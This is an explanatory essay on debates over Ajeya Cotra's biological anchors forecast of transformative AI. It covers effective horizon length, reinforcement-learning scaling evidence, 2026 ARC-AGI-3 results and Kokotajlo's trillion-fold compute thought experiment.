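# Does transformative AI need long-horizon training? The debate over Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecast

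## What effective horizon length means and why it changes the forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a long draft forecast of when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In the draft, usually called the biological anchors report, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparing it with things in nature that have produced intelligence, chiefly the human brain and animal evolution.

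Roughly, Cotra supposes that a model running on about as much computation as a human brain would be enough for transformative AI. She estimates how much computation it would take to train that model with the methods of 2020, and then estimates the year in which somebody would be able and willing to pay for that training, given that hardware gets cheaper, algorithms improve and budgets grow.

The middle step includes the effective horizon length, which Cotra called "my biggest source of uncertainty". It is how much experience a model must go through, on average, to yield one useful piece of feedback for training. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. The compute needed for training grows in direct proportion to this number, so moving from seconds to years multiplies it by millions. Much of the argument over her forecast has therefore been about the effective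 horizon length.

### The formula

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP per second. She raised that tenfold for the model, to 10^16, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The seconds here are subjective seconds, each being the amount of a model's experience that corresponds to one second of a human's. Clock time would be a poor measure because a computer can run a model much faster than real time. For text, a subjective second is about three or four words, which is what a person reads in one second.

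Cotra next estimated the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A typical network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, and Cotra guessed that the model would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per subjective second. These assumptions give a wide range of parameter counts, with a median of 3×10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

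Bigger models need more training data. Cotra assumed that the number of data points is K·P^α, where P is the number of parameters and K and α are constants. Theory suggests an α near 1. Published measurements ran from 0.37 to 1.39, depending on what the researchers had chosen to measure, and she settled on about 0.8. For a model of 3×10^14 parameters this comes to about 10^13 data points. The whole formula is then:

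> training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds per data point. Because of the exponent α, a model with ten times the parameters needs only about six times the data. Training compute is directly proportional to H, however, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much compute.

Multiplying the medians gives 10^16 × 10^13, or 10^29 FLOP for every subjective second of horizon. Cotra's own results come out about ten times higher, probably because she multiplied whole probability distributions and not just their middles, so H × 10^30 is the better rule of thumb. She split the possible horizons into three bands, each spanning a factor of a thousand:

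| Band | Range of H in subjective seconds | Middle of the band | H × 10^30 | Cotra's median FLOP | Her weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 | 32 seconds | 3×10^31 | 10^31 | 20% |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million | 8.8 hours | 3×10^34 | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 1 million to 1 billion | about 1 year | 3×10^37 | 10^38 | 15% |

The rule of thumb differs from Cotra's medians by a factor of three at either end, which is a very small error for this forecast.

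With a horizon of one year, which falls in the long band, a single data point takes 3×10^7 seconds × 10^16 FLOP per second, or 3×10^23 FLOP. That is about three times the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, which was the most compute-intensive published training run of the time at about 10^23 FLOP. The model needs some ten trillion such data points.

The weights are Cotra's probabilities that each band describes the route that would work with the least computation. She divided the other 35% as follows: 5% to the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, 10% to a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 10% to a rerun of evolution (about 10^41 FLOP), and 10% to the possibility that none of these would be enough. The genome route also assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years, so more of the forecast depends on long horizons than the 15%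 in the table.

Cotra combined all this with her forecasts of prices, algorithms and spending and got a median year of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought a reasonable person could defend a median as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

Cotra's median estimates of the computation needed for training differ by a factor of ten million between short and long horizons. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years until it hit a ceiling. At those rates, it takes about 18 years to cover the difference while spending grows, and nearly 30 once it stops growing.

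Progress since then has been much faster. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says Cotra's estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but puts algorithmic progress at 200% a year, where she had assumed 30%. It gives a combined growth rate of 10.7 times a year. If that pace holds, seven orders of magnitude would take about seven years. The horizon length therefore still affects the forecast date, but by much less than it did in 2020.

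### One episode, one data point

The data formula comes from supervised learning, in which the model gets a correct answer for every example. But a transformative model might have to learn by reinforcement learning, in which it acts for a while and then receives a reward based on how things turned out. To apply the formula, we then have to decide how many data points that experience counts as.

Cotra assumed that a full run over the effective horizon counts as one data point, however many actions the model takes during it, and that the scaling law otherwise carries over unchanged. The entire multiplier depends on this assumption. It has some logic, because training depends on how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. If the only evidence is a grade at the end, the model has to finish the run before the change can be judged.

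The horizon can be shorter than the task. Many training algorithms discount distant rewards, in which case the discount window sets the horizon. A game of Dota 2, a team battle game, lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI trained its Dota system with a horizon of only about two minutes. The system still played well, largely because its fast tactical fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

Language modelling has the shortest horizon on the scale. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the text immediately shows whether the prediction was right. By Cotra's conversion, a person reads about three tokens a second, so a language model gets roughly ten thousand corrections from an hour of reading. A model that spent two subjective years on a novel and then received a single grade would get one correction in that time. Cotra expected that even a customer-service system, whose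 calls last minutes, would have a horizon much shorter than a call, because much of what it must learn is plain English, which has a horizon close to one token.

Cotra put some weight on long horizons, even though so much useful work has short ones, because a transformative model might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution may have needed whole generations to select for that ability. Real training also mixes feedback at many timescales, so H is some kind of average, and its value depends a lot on how one calculates that average.

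### The other "horizon"

Since 2025, "horizon" has had a second and much better-known meaning in AI forecasting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure called the task time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's task time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of the measure, calls it "horizon length", which is easily confused with Cotra's "effective horizon length" but means something different.

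Effective horizon length is a property of a training process. Task time horizon is a property of the finished model. Take Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its task time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If Anthropic spent most of the model's training computation on predicting the next token, as developers of language models have usually done, then most of its feedback arrived several times per subjective second. Such a model is short on Cotra's measure and long on METR's. (The newest models are longer still: Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November update that they finish tasks of about a human working week.)

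The 12 hours measure how hard the task is for a person, not how long the model runs. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model's horizon also varies with the type of task. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, which would make no sense if the measure described how the model was trained. The dispute is more or less about whether training has to be long-horizon in Cotra's sense to produce a model with a long horizon in METR's sense.

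### Is the multiplier real?

So far, the claim that longer horizons multiply the need for data is only an assumption. Some of the best evidence on it comes from OpenAI. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained models of many sizes on three video games from the Procgen benchmark, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task of their own.

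A language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model grows, but game scores don't improve as smoothly. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, a model needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. "Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning" therefore replaces the score with intrinsic performance, the smallest amount of computation with which any model in the same family reaches that score. On this scale, the irregular learning curves became regular, and performance followed a power law in model size and in the amount of experience, much as it does for language models.

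Hilton and colleagues found that the best model size for a given compute budget grew as the budget raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.8, a range that includes the values for language models. This moderately supports Cotra's formula, which applies a law from supervised learning to reinforcement learning. However, the range corresponds to values of Cotra's α from 1.5 down to 0.25, and they advise against relying on the exact figures, partly because they could not tune the learning rate separately for every budget.

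The constant in front of the power law varied far more than experimental error could explain. A model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the toy task at its shortest horizon. Something besides model size is therefore multiplying the amount of training needed, and it may be the horizon length.

The toy task isolates that question. At each step the model sees a random handwritten digit, names it, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. Each digit is unrelated to the one before, so it makes sense to credit each reward to the latest answer alone. The experimenters instead had the algorithm credit each reward to earlier answers as well, over a window of h steps, and varied h from 1 to 256. Raising h left the task unchanged but made it harder for the algorithm to tell which answer had earned which reward.

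The theory for this case is simple enough to state. Training follows a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the parameters, and estimates it from noisy samples. Hilton and colleagues derived that the variance of the estimate is approximately

> Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is noise inherent in the task and Π is noise from misplaced credit. At h = 1 the second term vanishes. For large h it grows in proportion to h. Since c times the variance requires c times the samples to average it out, the number of samples should be a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon. They then counted how many steps it took to get 99% of the digits right, and the counts followed that line closely, with a worse fit at short horizons and for the larger models.

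Cotra's formula makes the number of samples proportional to horizon length and leaves out the constant term, which can matter a lot. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a task takes 1,000 samples plus one more for each step of horizon. Going from a horizon of 1 to 100 then increases the samples needed by about a tenth, while going from 10,000 to a million multiplies them by about 90. Cotra's formula would multiply them by 100 in both cases, which is about right in the second and badly wrong in the first. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether realistic tasks ever reach the point where the constant stops mattering. Taken alone, the constant means that lengthening the horizon increases the samples needed by less than she assumed. But the toy task gives a reward at every step and requires no exploration, whereas tasks with long horizons usually have rare rewards and require a lot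 of exploration, which raises the number of samples again. Applying the result to Cotra's forecast also means extrapolating from 256 steps to a billion seconds.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about the parallels between brains and deep learning, rejected the concept, arguing that if horizon length were real, it would already be in the machine learning literature. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that the scaling function was not weird, the horizon constant was not arbitrary, and an appeal to authority did not persuade him. Cannell said he had meant a prediction that if the effect were real, researchers fitting scaling laws would see it and have to model it. He concluded that Cotra's side had to show that horizon length explains anything in existing deep learning.

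Cannell also offered two charitable readings of effective horizon length. It might stand for the scarcity of rewards in reinforcement learning, but he argued that this scarcity has little effect on brains or advanced networks, because both learn from much denser signals by predicting their own inputs. Or it might stand for meta-learning, which means training a model to become good at learning new skills by itself. In that case, he said, developers would skip the technique if it were too expensive, and skipping it wouldn't slow them down, because meta-learning is optional.

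Kokotajlo took Cannell to be claiming that AI about as impressive as a bee or a raven already existed, whereas Cotra's method with medium horizons would have predicted it for around 2030. That would count against the horizon multiplier, but Kokotajlo wasn't ready to grant that such AI existed. He did think Cannell had a good point that artificial networks seemed to match primates at vision, and he asked to see the calculations, which he said would be fairly strong evidence for shorter timelines. Cannell added a summary of the evidence that vision networks match the primate visual cortex and that language models match the brain's language areas. He admitted that whole animals are harder to compare, since hardly anyone funds serious attempts to build an artificial cat.

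Kokotajlo was defending the framework here more than long horizons. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's announcement of the draft, he had called it the best thing anyone had written on the subject. In the same comment, he said that her estimates of the computation required should be substantially lower.

The OpenAI experiments partly meet Cannell's first demand. Their scaling law includes a horizon term and predicts how much experience a learner needs, though only in a toy task, and they make the horizon a plausible explanation for part of the 2,000-fold gap between Dota 2 and the digit task. They don't address his point about dense signals. The digit-reading model needed more experience because the experimenters imposed a long horizon on it, and a developer who can get feedback at every token has no reason to do the same. Cotra's case for long horizons then depends on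 a transformative model needing meta-learning, which Cannell regarded as optional.

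## The argument that AI must be trained over long horizons to learn like a human

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how little experience people need to learn. A professional player of StarCraft or Dota 2 has usually practised for a few years. In training, DeepMind's AlphaStar played 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, and OpenAI's Dota system played 7,000 subjective years of Dota. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. It was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that consists of working with language.

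From this gap she argued roughly as follows:

1. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a human does.
2. Hand-written training algorithms learn far less efficiently than people and don't seem on track to catch up soon. Developers will therefore probably have to train the ability to learn, which is meta-learning.
3. Natural selection seems to have produced this ability over many generations, each lasting months or years. It may therefore take about that much experience to tell which of two similar models is the better learner.

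If all three hold, the effective horizon length for this part of the training is months or years.

The first premise comes from what Cotra thought a transformative model would do. It might take over a large share of existing jobs, and have to learn new skills at work as a new employee does. Or it might speed up research on other powerful technologies, and have to work in a difficult field with very little help because human researchers couldn't keep up with it. In both cases it would constantly encounter things that weren't in its training data.

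The hand-written algorithm she had in mind was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which nearly all deep learning uses. After each batch of data, SGD nudges the parameters along the gradient, following the same rule whatever the data contain. A person, by contrast, can work out what a surprising fact means and completely revise one belief without changing the others. Researchers had used SGD for decades without making it much more sample-efficient, so Cotra doubted that they would soon design a learning rule as good as a human's. In meta-learning, SGD still trains the model, but the model acquires its own way of learning, which can be much more sophisticated than SGD.

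For the third premise, Cotra looked at animals. Dogs learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep, though neither task existed in their ancestral environment. She inferred that hundreds of millions of generations of natural selection had tuned brains for learning. She took only the length of a single trial from evolution, and she called even that a "naive" default. She did not claim that developers would need as much computation as evolution used.

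This kind of training might put several copies of a model in a simulated world, where they compete and cooperate for subjective years before the training algorithm compares how much reward they collected. Human speed corresponds to ten or fewer steps per second, but the model would have to take thousands per second for training to finish in a practical amount of time. OpenAI had done something similar on a very small scale with a game of hide-and-seek, in which two teams of agents developed strategies and counter-strategies they had not been taught.

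### What it would cost to learn a video game

Meta-learning had not achieved much by 2020. As far as Cotra knew, no model had learned by itself anything that takes a person more than a few minutes to learn, such as how to play a new video game. She thought the cost might explain this, and estimated what it would take to train a model that learns an unfamiliar game as fast as a person:

> 3,600 seconds × 10^11 FLOP per second × 1,700 × (3×10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2×10^25 FLOP

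The 3,600 seconds are the horizon. A person typically needs a few hours to get good at a new game, and Cotra assumed one hour. The model has 3×10^9 parameters and runs on 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, which puts it somewhere between a bee and a mouse. The rest is her data formula with the constant filled in. It comes to about 65 billion data points, each an hour of play, or more than seven million years of gaming. At her price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the training would have cost about $200 million in 2020. (The draft prints 10^11 in place of the number of parameters, a slip that would raise the cost to about $4 billion. Her stated result matches the version above.)

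This was about 200 times the computation used for AlphaStar, for a product of little commercial value, so unsurprisingly nobody had paid for it. Her theory is therefore consistent with the failures of meta-learning up to 2020, but that is only weak evidence for it, since the failures could have had other causes. A much lower figure would have counted against the theory. She used that reasoning against her own genome route, which assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as a genome has bytes. On that assumption, the game-learner would have cost two or three million dollars, and somebody should already have built one.

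### Does it take a generation to judge a learner?

The third premise looks like the weakest of the three. Generations are long because animals have to grow up before they can breed, and natural selection can only act on how many offspring they leave. But a developer can check after an hour whether a model has learned anything.

Cotra herself gave several reasons why the horizon might be shorter than evolution suggests:

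- People can reward behaviour that pays off later, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth years before the benefit shows.
- A model can build a long decision out of short steps of reasoning, and then learn to produce the final answer directly. DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero learned in roughly this way, by searching ahead and training on the results of the search.
- Skills may carry over from short problems to long ones. A model that has really learned the rules of addition can add numbers longer than any it has practised on.
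- Much valuable work comes in short episodes anyway. A doctor or a lawyer often has to understand a new problem and give advice within hours or days.

She also pointed out that the long-horizon part of a task may be very simple. Suppose a robot has to learn to walk, which is complicated but gives feedback at every step, and that walking left brings a reward after 10,000 steps. To use invented numbers, if learning to walk takes a million data points and learning the direction takes ten, the average horizon is only about 1.1 steps. It is hard to say how closely real tasks resemble this one. Cotra expected such methods to need a lot of infrastructure and know-how, and thought they were more likely to bring horizons down to minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

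Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the draft in his weekly alignment newsletter, agreed with her reasons and added another. If meta-learning takes too much compute, he argued, developers can train a model directly on a transformative task with a shorter horizon, such as scientific research. If a scientist needed a whole year to produce the equivalent of one data point, the horizon would be about 2,000 working hours, or 7×10^6 seconds, which is near the bottom of Cotra's long band. Shah considered even this a very conservative overestimate.

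Taken at face value, a horizon of one working year doesn't lower the compute estimate much. By the rule of thumb of H × 10^30, it implies 7×10^36 FLOP, about a fifth of the figure for the middle of the long band and still some 200 times the figure for the middle of the medium band. The argument's strength comes from his claim that a year is far too long, which seems right, since scientists often find out within hours or days whether a program runs or an experiment has worked.

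Shah's reply shortens the horizon but doesn't remove the need to learn. Research is one of Cotra's own examples of work that requires efficient learning, and a model that trains on year-long research projects is rewarded for picking up new ideas along the way. It is therefore doing meta-learning with a horizon of one working year. Shah more or less accepted this. He guessed that developers would in practice train something like a meta-learner, and suspected that the skill wouldn't require such long horizons on average.

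Shah gave short horizons a 30% weight, medium 40% and long 10%, compared with Cotra's 20%, 30% and 15%. He also dropped the genome route, because he did not expect the usual scaling laws to hold for a model with so few parameters. Both changes point towards cheaper training and an earlier date. But his median date for transformative AI was about 2055, later than Cotra's 2050.

Shah's median was later than Cotra's partly because he doubted her spending forecast, which had someone spending $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. Even if the whole project cost only ten times as much as the final run, it would have cost $10 billion, about 40% of Google's annual research and development spending at the time. Shah thought such figures were closer to an upper bound than to a prediction. He also expected delays from making models aligned, robust and reliable, and possibly from a public backlash,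 whereas Cotra had assumed that delays and shortcuts would roughly cancel out. Shah said that if this had been his only disagreement with her, he would have moved the date from 2052 to somewhere between 2055 and 2060. So his later median is no evidence that he believed in long horizons. The part of it that rested on spending now looks weak, because Cotra's spending forecast turned out to be close.

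### Cotra's change of mind

In 2022 Cotra gave up the first premise. In her draft, she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research would probably be enough. Suppose human researchers are ten years away from building an AI scientist. With AI systems that make their field move ten times as fast, they would be one year away. Those systems wouldn't have to learn as efficiently as the AI scientist they help build.

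She thought AI research suited short-horizon training unusually well. There is a huge amount of code to learn from, including public repositories, companies' internal code and possibly records of what programmers type. A program also shows most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and laboratory work that went into it. And a system can make progress by trying many small changes to existing methods, which keeps it close to what it has seen in training.

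Her probabilities moved a good deal:

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Transformative AI by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Median year | about 2050 | about 2040 |

She also gave a 15% chance by 2030. Her new view of meta-learning was one reason for these estimates. Another was her finding that computation in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed.

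Some readers thought the new argument reached its conclusion too quickly. One objected that AI research depends on computation at least as much as on labour, and that the recent results that had surprised forecasters came from fairly simple techniques using enormous amounts of computation. If so, automating the researchers would speed up the field by much less than a factor of ten. Another doubted that small changes to existing methods would ever add up to a new learning algorithm. Both objections are good reasons to doubt the speed-up, but they do little to revive the original argument because they don't show that an AI that does research needs long-horizon training.

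Cotra said she had seen little evidence in two years that meta-learning no longer required much training. Language models could pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, such as English sentences followed by their French translations, but she argued that a bilingual person would see the pattern almost at once, so the model wasn't doing anything that takes a person long to learn. EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, did not impress her either. In that time it learned things like how the paddle moves left and right, which takes a person perhaps 15 to 60 seconds.

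She then said that a model would show human-like learning if, after training on a number of video games, it could learn to play a new one decently within a few hours of experience. For SGD itself to count as human-like, she said, a model would have to do well at language after training on no more words than a person encounters in a lifetime.

### Games nobody has seen before

A benchmark released in March 2026 is very close to her first test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a collection of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player isn't given instructions or told the goal. The designers tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the collection, and they avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two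 of them finished. Most games take a person a few minutes, and none should take much more than 20.

The score for each level depends on how many moves the player needs. If a person clears a level in 10 moves and a model takes 100, the model scores the square of 10/100, or 1%. Blind trial and error therefore scores close to zero, and the benchmark roughly measures how much experience a learner uses, which is what Cotra cared about.

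When the benchmark came out, Claude Opus 4.6 did best among the leading models, scoring 0.5%. The Foundation wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that AI reasoning still depended on domain knowledge in a way human reasoning does not. In late July, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test and 99.9% on a second version described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

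The two versions of the test differ in what the model can remember. In the standard version, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long histories to fit. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, as many reports did, because Sol's figure came from the standard test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that Sol's score tripled with the same kind of memory turned on. Still, 62.7% on the standard test is a very large rise in six months.

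Part of the rise may reflect better vision. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level of all five. The public games are easier than the hidden ones and the copies weren't exact, but this suggests that some models could already work out unfamiliar rules when their ARC-AGI-3 scores were still low.

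With the fuller memory, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves, even on games that an AI could finish. EfficientZero failed this same comparison, in which the player has to find out what the controls do and what to aim for.

These results meet the test that Cotra set in 2022. The models play unfamiliar games well after the equivalent of minutes of human experience, where she allowed hours. Developers may have trained them on similar games, which would make the results a weaker measure of general intelligence, but her test allowed training on other games. It is less clear how much the test proves, because the games are short, respond the same way every time, and have definite solutions. Cotra was interested in skills that take people a long time to learn, and a 20-minute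 puzzle is at the easy end of that range. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, which takes a person many hours, but the game is old and famous, so the model's training data probably included a good deal about it.

### What is left of the argument

The new results count against the first half of Cotra's original worry, that models can't learn new things efficiently, but somewhat support her idea of how models would become able to. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it plays, so whatever Astra learns about a game goes into its notes and preserved reasoning, where it writes down the rules in its own compact notation and uses them to plan. SGD has therefore produced a model that learns by a process other than SGD, which is what Cotra meant by meta-learning.

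SGD alone has done less well, though not badly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best entry in a preview of ARC-AGI-3, a reinforcement learning system called StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. The survey also describes systems that train briefly on each puzzle in the older, non-interactive ARC tests and can beat models that rely on pretraining alone. In those narrow settings, hand-written algorithms can learn from a few examples. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline, and credits the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. But none of these results comes close to Cotra's second test, learning a language from as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

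As for the third premise, nobody has trained a brain-sized model with year-long horizons as she described, because nobody could afford to, so models learned to learn new games without that training. Her median for the long band was 10^38 FLOP. Starting from AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and applying the growth rate of 10.7 times a year from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the largest runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10^30 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, a hundred million times less than her median.

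That doesn't refute her, however. She estimated that training a model to master a new game in an hour would take 2×10^25 FLOP, which by the same reckoning was within reach by about 2022. If anything, success came a few years later than her estimate allowed, perhaps because paying for it wasn't a priority for anyone. An ARC-AGI-3 game lasts about 1,200 seconds at most, so even a developer who gave feedback only at the end of each game would be training at the border between short and medium horizons. The scores show that training at horizons like these can produce a model that learns small games efficiently, but they can't show that it produces one that learns a profession efficiently.

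To learn like a human, a model would need what researchers call continual learning, the ability to go on acquiring skills over months without losing the earlier ones. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this, since every game is a fresh start. But according to ARC Prize, Astra at its low setting for reasoning effort scored 17.5% with only its own notes and 98% when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which suggests that memory could be the harder part. If losing track of its own reasoning lowers a model's score that much within a 20-minute game, it could do far more harm over a year in a job. Better memory software might fix this cheaply, without long-horizon training. But if a model can only learn to use a year's experience well by practising it, then Cotra's third premise could still hold for the kind of learning she originally had in mind.

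## Kokotajlo's thought experiment: a trillion times more computation

Cotra had asked how much computation a transformative model would need. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, instead asked what researchers could build with a trillion times more computation (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs).

In Kokotajlo's scenario, all the world's computers become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, and the deep learning boom of the next five years happens on those machines. DeepMind, which actually used about 10^23 FLOP on AlphaStar, can use 10^35. Small academic projects go from about 10^20 FLOP to 10^32. Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that transformative AI appears by the end of 2020.

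This is a vivid way of asking whether 10^35 FLOP would be enough to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Cotra's forecast starts from a probability distribution over how much computation that training would require, so an answer to Kokotajlo's question can go straight into her model. Kokotajlo measured her graph with a ruler and found that she gave roughly a 50% probability that 10^35 FLOP would be enough.

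### Five ways to spend the computation

Kokotajlo, who stressed that he was a philosopher and not an AI scientist, sketched five projects:

- **OmegaStar** is AlphaStar with ten million times as many parameters, which makes it about as big as a human brain. It practises all 30,000 games on the Steam platform, each for as long as AlphaStar practised StarCraft, and also learns to predict text, images and video.
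- **Amp(GPT-7)** is an enormous language model whose copies work together in large organisations.
- **Crystal Nights** reruns evolution in a virtual world. Cotra's estimate for evolution was 10^41 FLOP, so the project has to be a million times more efficient. The designers start with large-brained land animals, make big brains cheap to run, and scatter puzzles around that dispense food to whoever solves them.
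- **Skunkworks** searches for better machines in very detailed engineering simulations. NASA had done this on a small scale with spacecraft antennas. In tests, a pair of antennas from an evolutionary search reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair that a contractor had designed.
- **Neuromorph** starts from a scan of a human brain, fills in the unknown details at random but in a biologically plausible way, and runs the result for a simulated year to see if it learns anything. One run costs about 10^25 FLOP, so the budget covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

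He thought each of the five would probably produce something transformative within five years, though he said he wasn't sure Skunkworks would be a big deal.

Amp(GPT-7) is the project closest to what AI companies have since done. It goes like this:

1. Train GPT-7, a model with 10^17 parameters, on 10^17 data points of text, audio and video. Both numbers are almost a million times GPT-3's. At six FLOP per parameter per data point, this takes 6×10^34 FLOP. The scaling trends of the time suggested that a model far smaller than this would already predict text about as well as possible.
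2. Let the public write a library of prompts that work like functions in a program. One breaks a vague question into concrete ones, another makes a plan for reaching a goal, and another rates a text for accuracy.
3. Fine-tune GPT-7 on the library, so that it can call these functions and write new ones.
4. Combine the functions into what Kokotajlo called bureaucracies. To check an article, for instance, one function extracts the factual claims, another writes a search query for each claim, and another compares the results with the claim. The most ambitious bureaucracy is an agent that runs continuously, makes plans, and leaves notes for itself, including a file that describes its goals.
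5. Run 50,000 different bureaucracies for 100 million function calls each, which is about three years at one subjective second per call. Keep and copy the ones that do best, and repeat for 50,000 generations.

Kokotajlo put the cost of the last step at

> 50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 × 10^17 × 6 = 1.5×10^35 FLOP

A commenter pointed out that running a model takes only about two FLOP per parameter, since the other four are used only in training. This lowers the estimate for the last step to 5×10^34 FLOP and the total for the project to about 10^35, as intended. But the calculation also assumes that each call processes a single token, which the same commenter called unrealistic. With 100 tokens per call, the last step would take fifty times the entire budget, and the project would need shorter runs or fewer generations.

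### What 10^35 has to do with horizon length

Cotra's medians for the short and medium bands, 10^31 and 3×10^34 FLOP, fit within the budget. Her median for the long band, 10^38 FLOP, is a thousand times the budget. If training takes roughly H × 10^30 FLOP for a horizon of H subjective seconds, the budget allows a horizon of 10^5 subjective seconds, or about 28 hours. So the scenario should produce a transformative model if one can learn from feedback once a day, but ordinary training won't be enough if each piece of feedback takes a year.

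But horizon length explains only part of the disagreement. Of the 35% that Cotra put well above 10^35, only 15 points were for long horizons. The other 20 were for a rerun of evolution and for the chance that none of her routes would be enough. The rest of her 50% above 10^35 came from the upper ends of her estimates for the routes that need less computation. Even if she decided that long horizons were unnecessary and moved all 15 points below 10^35, she would put only about 65% below it.

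Kokotajlo's answer was 90%. He would have said 99% based on his own reasoning, but lowered it to allow for unknown unknowns and for people who disagreed. After talking to some of those people, he came down to 80%. Of the remaining 20%, he gave about 5% to the projects failing because scaling laws break down or for similar reasons, 10% to the horizon argument being right, and 5% to things he hadn't thought of. Some people had told him that 80% looked right, but that they would cut it to 50% because forecasters in this field are biased towards short timelines. He refused to make that cut because he thought biases in the other direction, such as wanting to look respectable, were probably stronger.

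Kokotajlo gave the horizon argument only a 10% probability because, to rule out every project, it would have to apply to evolving bureaucracies and simulated animals as well as to ordinary training. That would make it an "Iron Law of Learning".

This argument is stronger than it may seem, because three of the projects do include very long horizons. A bureaucracy runs for three subjective years before anyone scores it, and a Neuromorph brain runs for one. These projects save computation by using fewer runs. Amp(GPT-7) gets 2.5 billion scores from its three-year runs, about 4,000 times fewer than the ten trillion data points Cotra's formula requires for a brain-sized model. That is too few to train GPT-7 itself, but GPT-7 has already learned what it knows from predicting data, and the scores are needed only to select a good arrangement of prompts and notes. Cotra's genome route relies on the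 same saving, which is why its median was only about 3×10^33 FLOP despite horizons of years.

So the horizon argument rules out these projects only if the part that needs long-horizon feedback is large. Nobody knew how large it was, and "every one of the projects" is a less demanding condition than it sounds if they all share that uncertainty. Kokotajlo's 10% is also not far below Cotra's 15%. They disagreed more about the other reasons 10^35 FLOP might be too little.

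### Ten years earlier

Kokotajlo estimated how much Cotra's date would change if she raised her probability that 10^35 is enough from 50% to 80%. That moves 30 points of probability from above 10^35 to below it, and he spread them in proportion to the probability already there. The routes needing the least computation, which filled her first 30 points, made up 60% of the probability below 10^35, so they get 18 of the new points. Her old 30th percentile becomes the 48th, nearly the median. In her spreadsheet the 30th percentile was a little after 2040 and the median a little after 2050, so her median forecast moves about ten years earlier.

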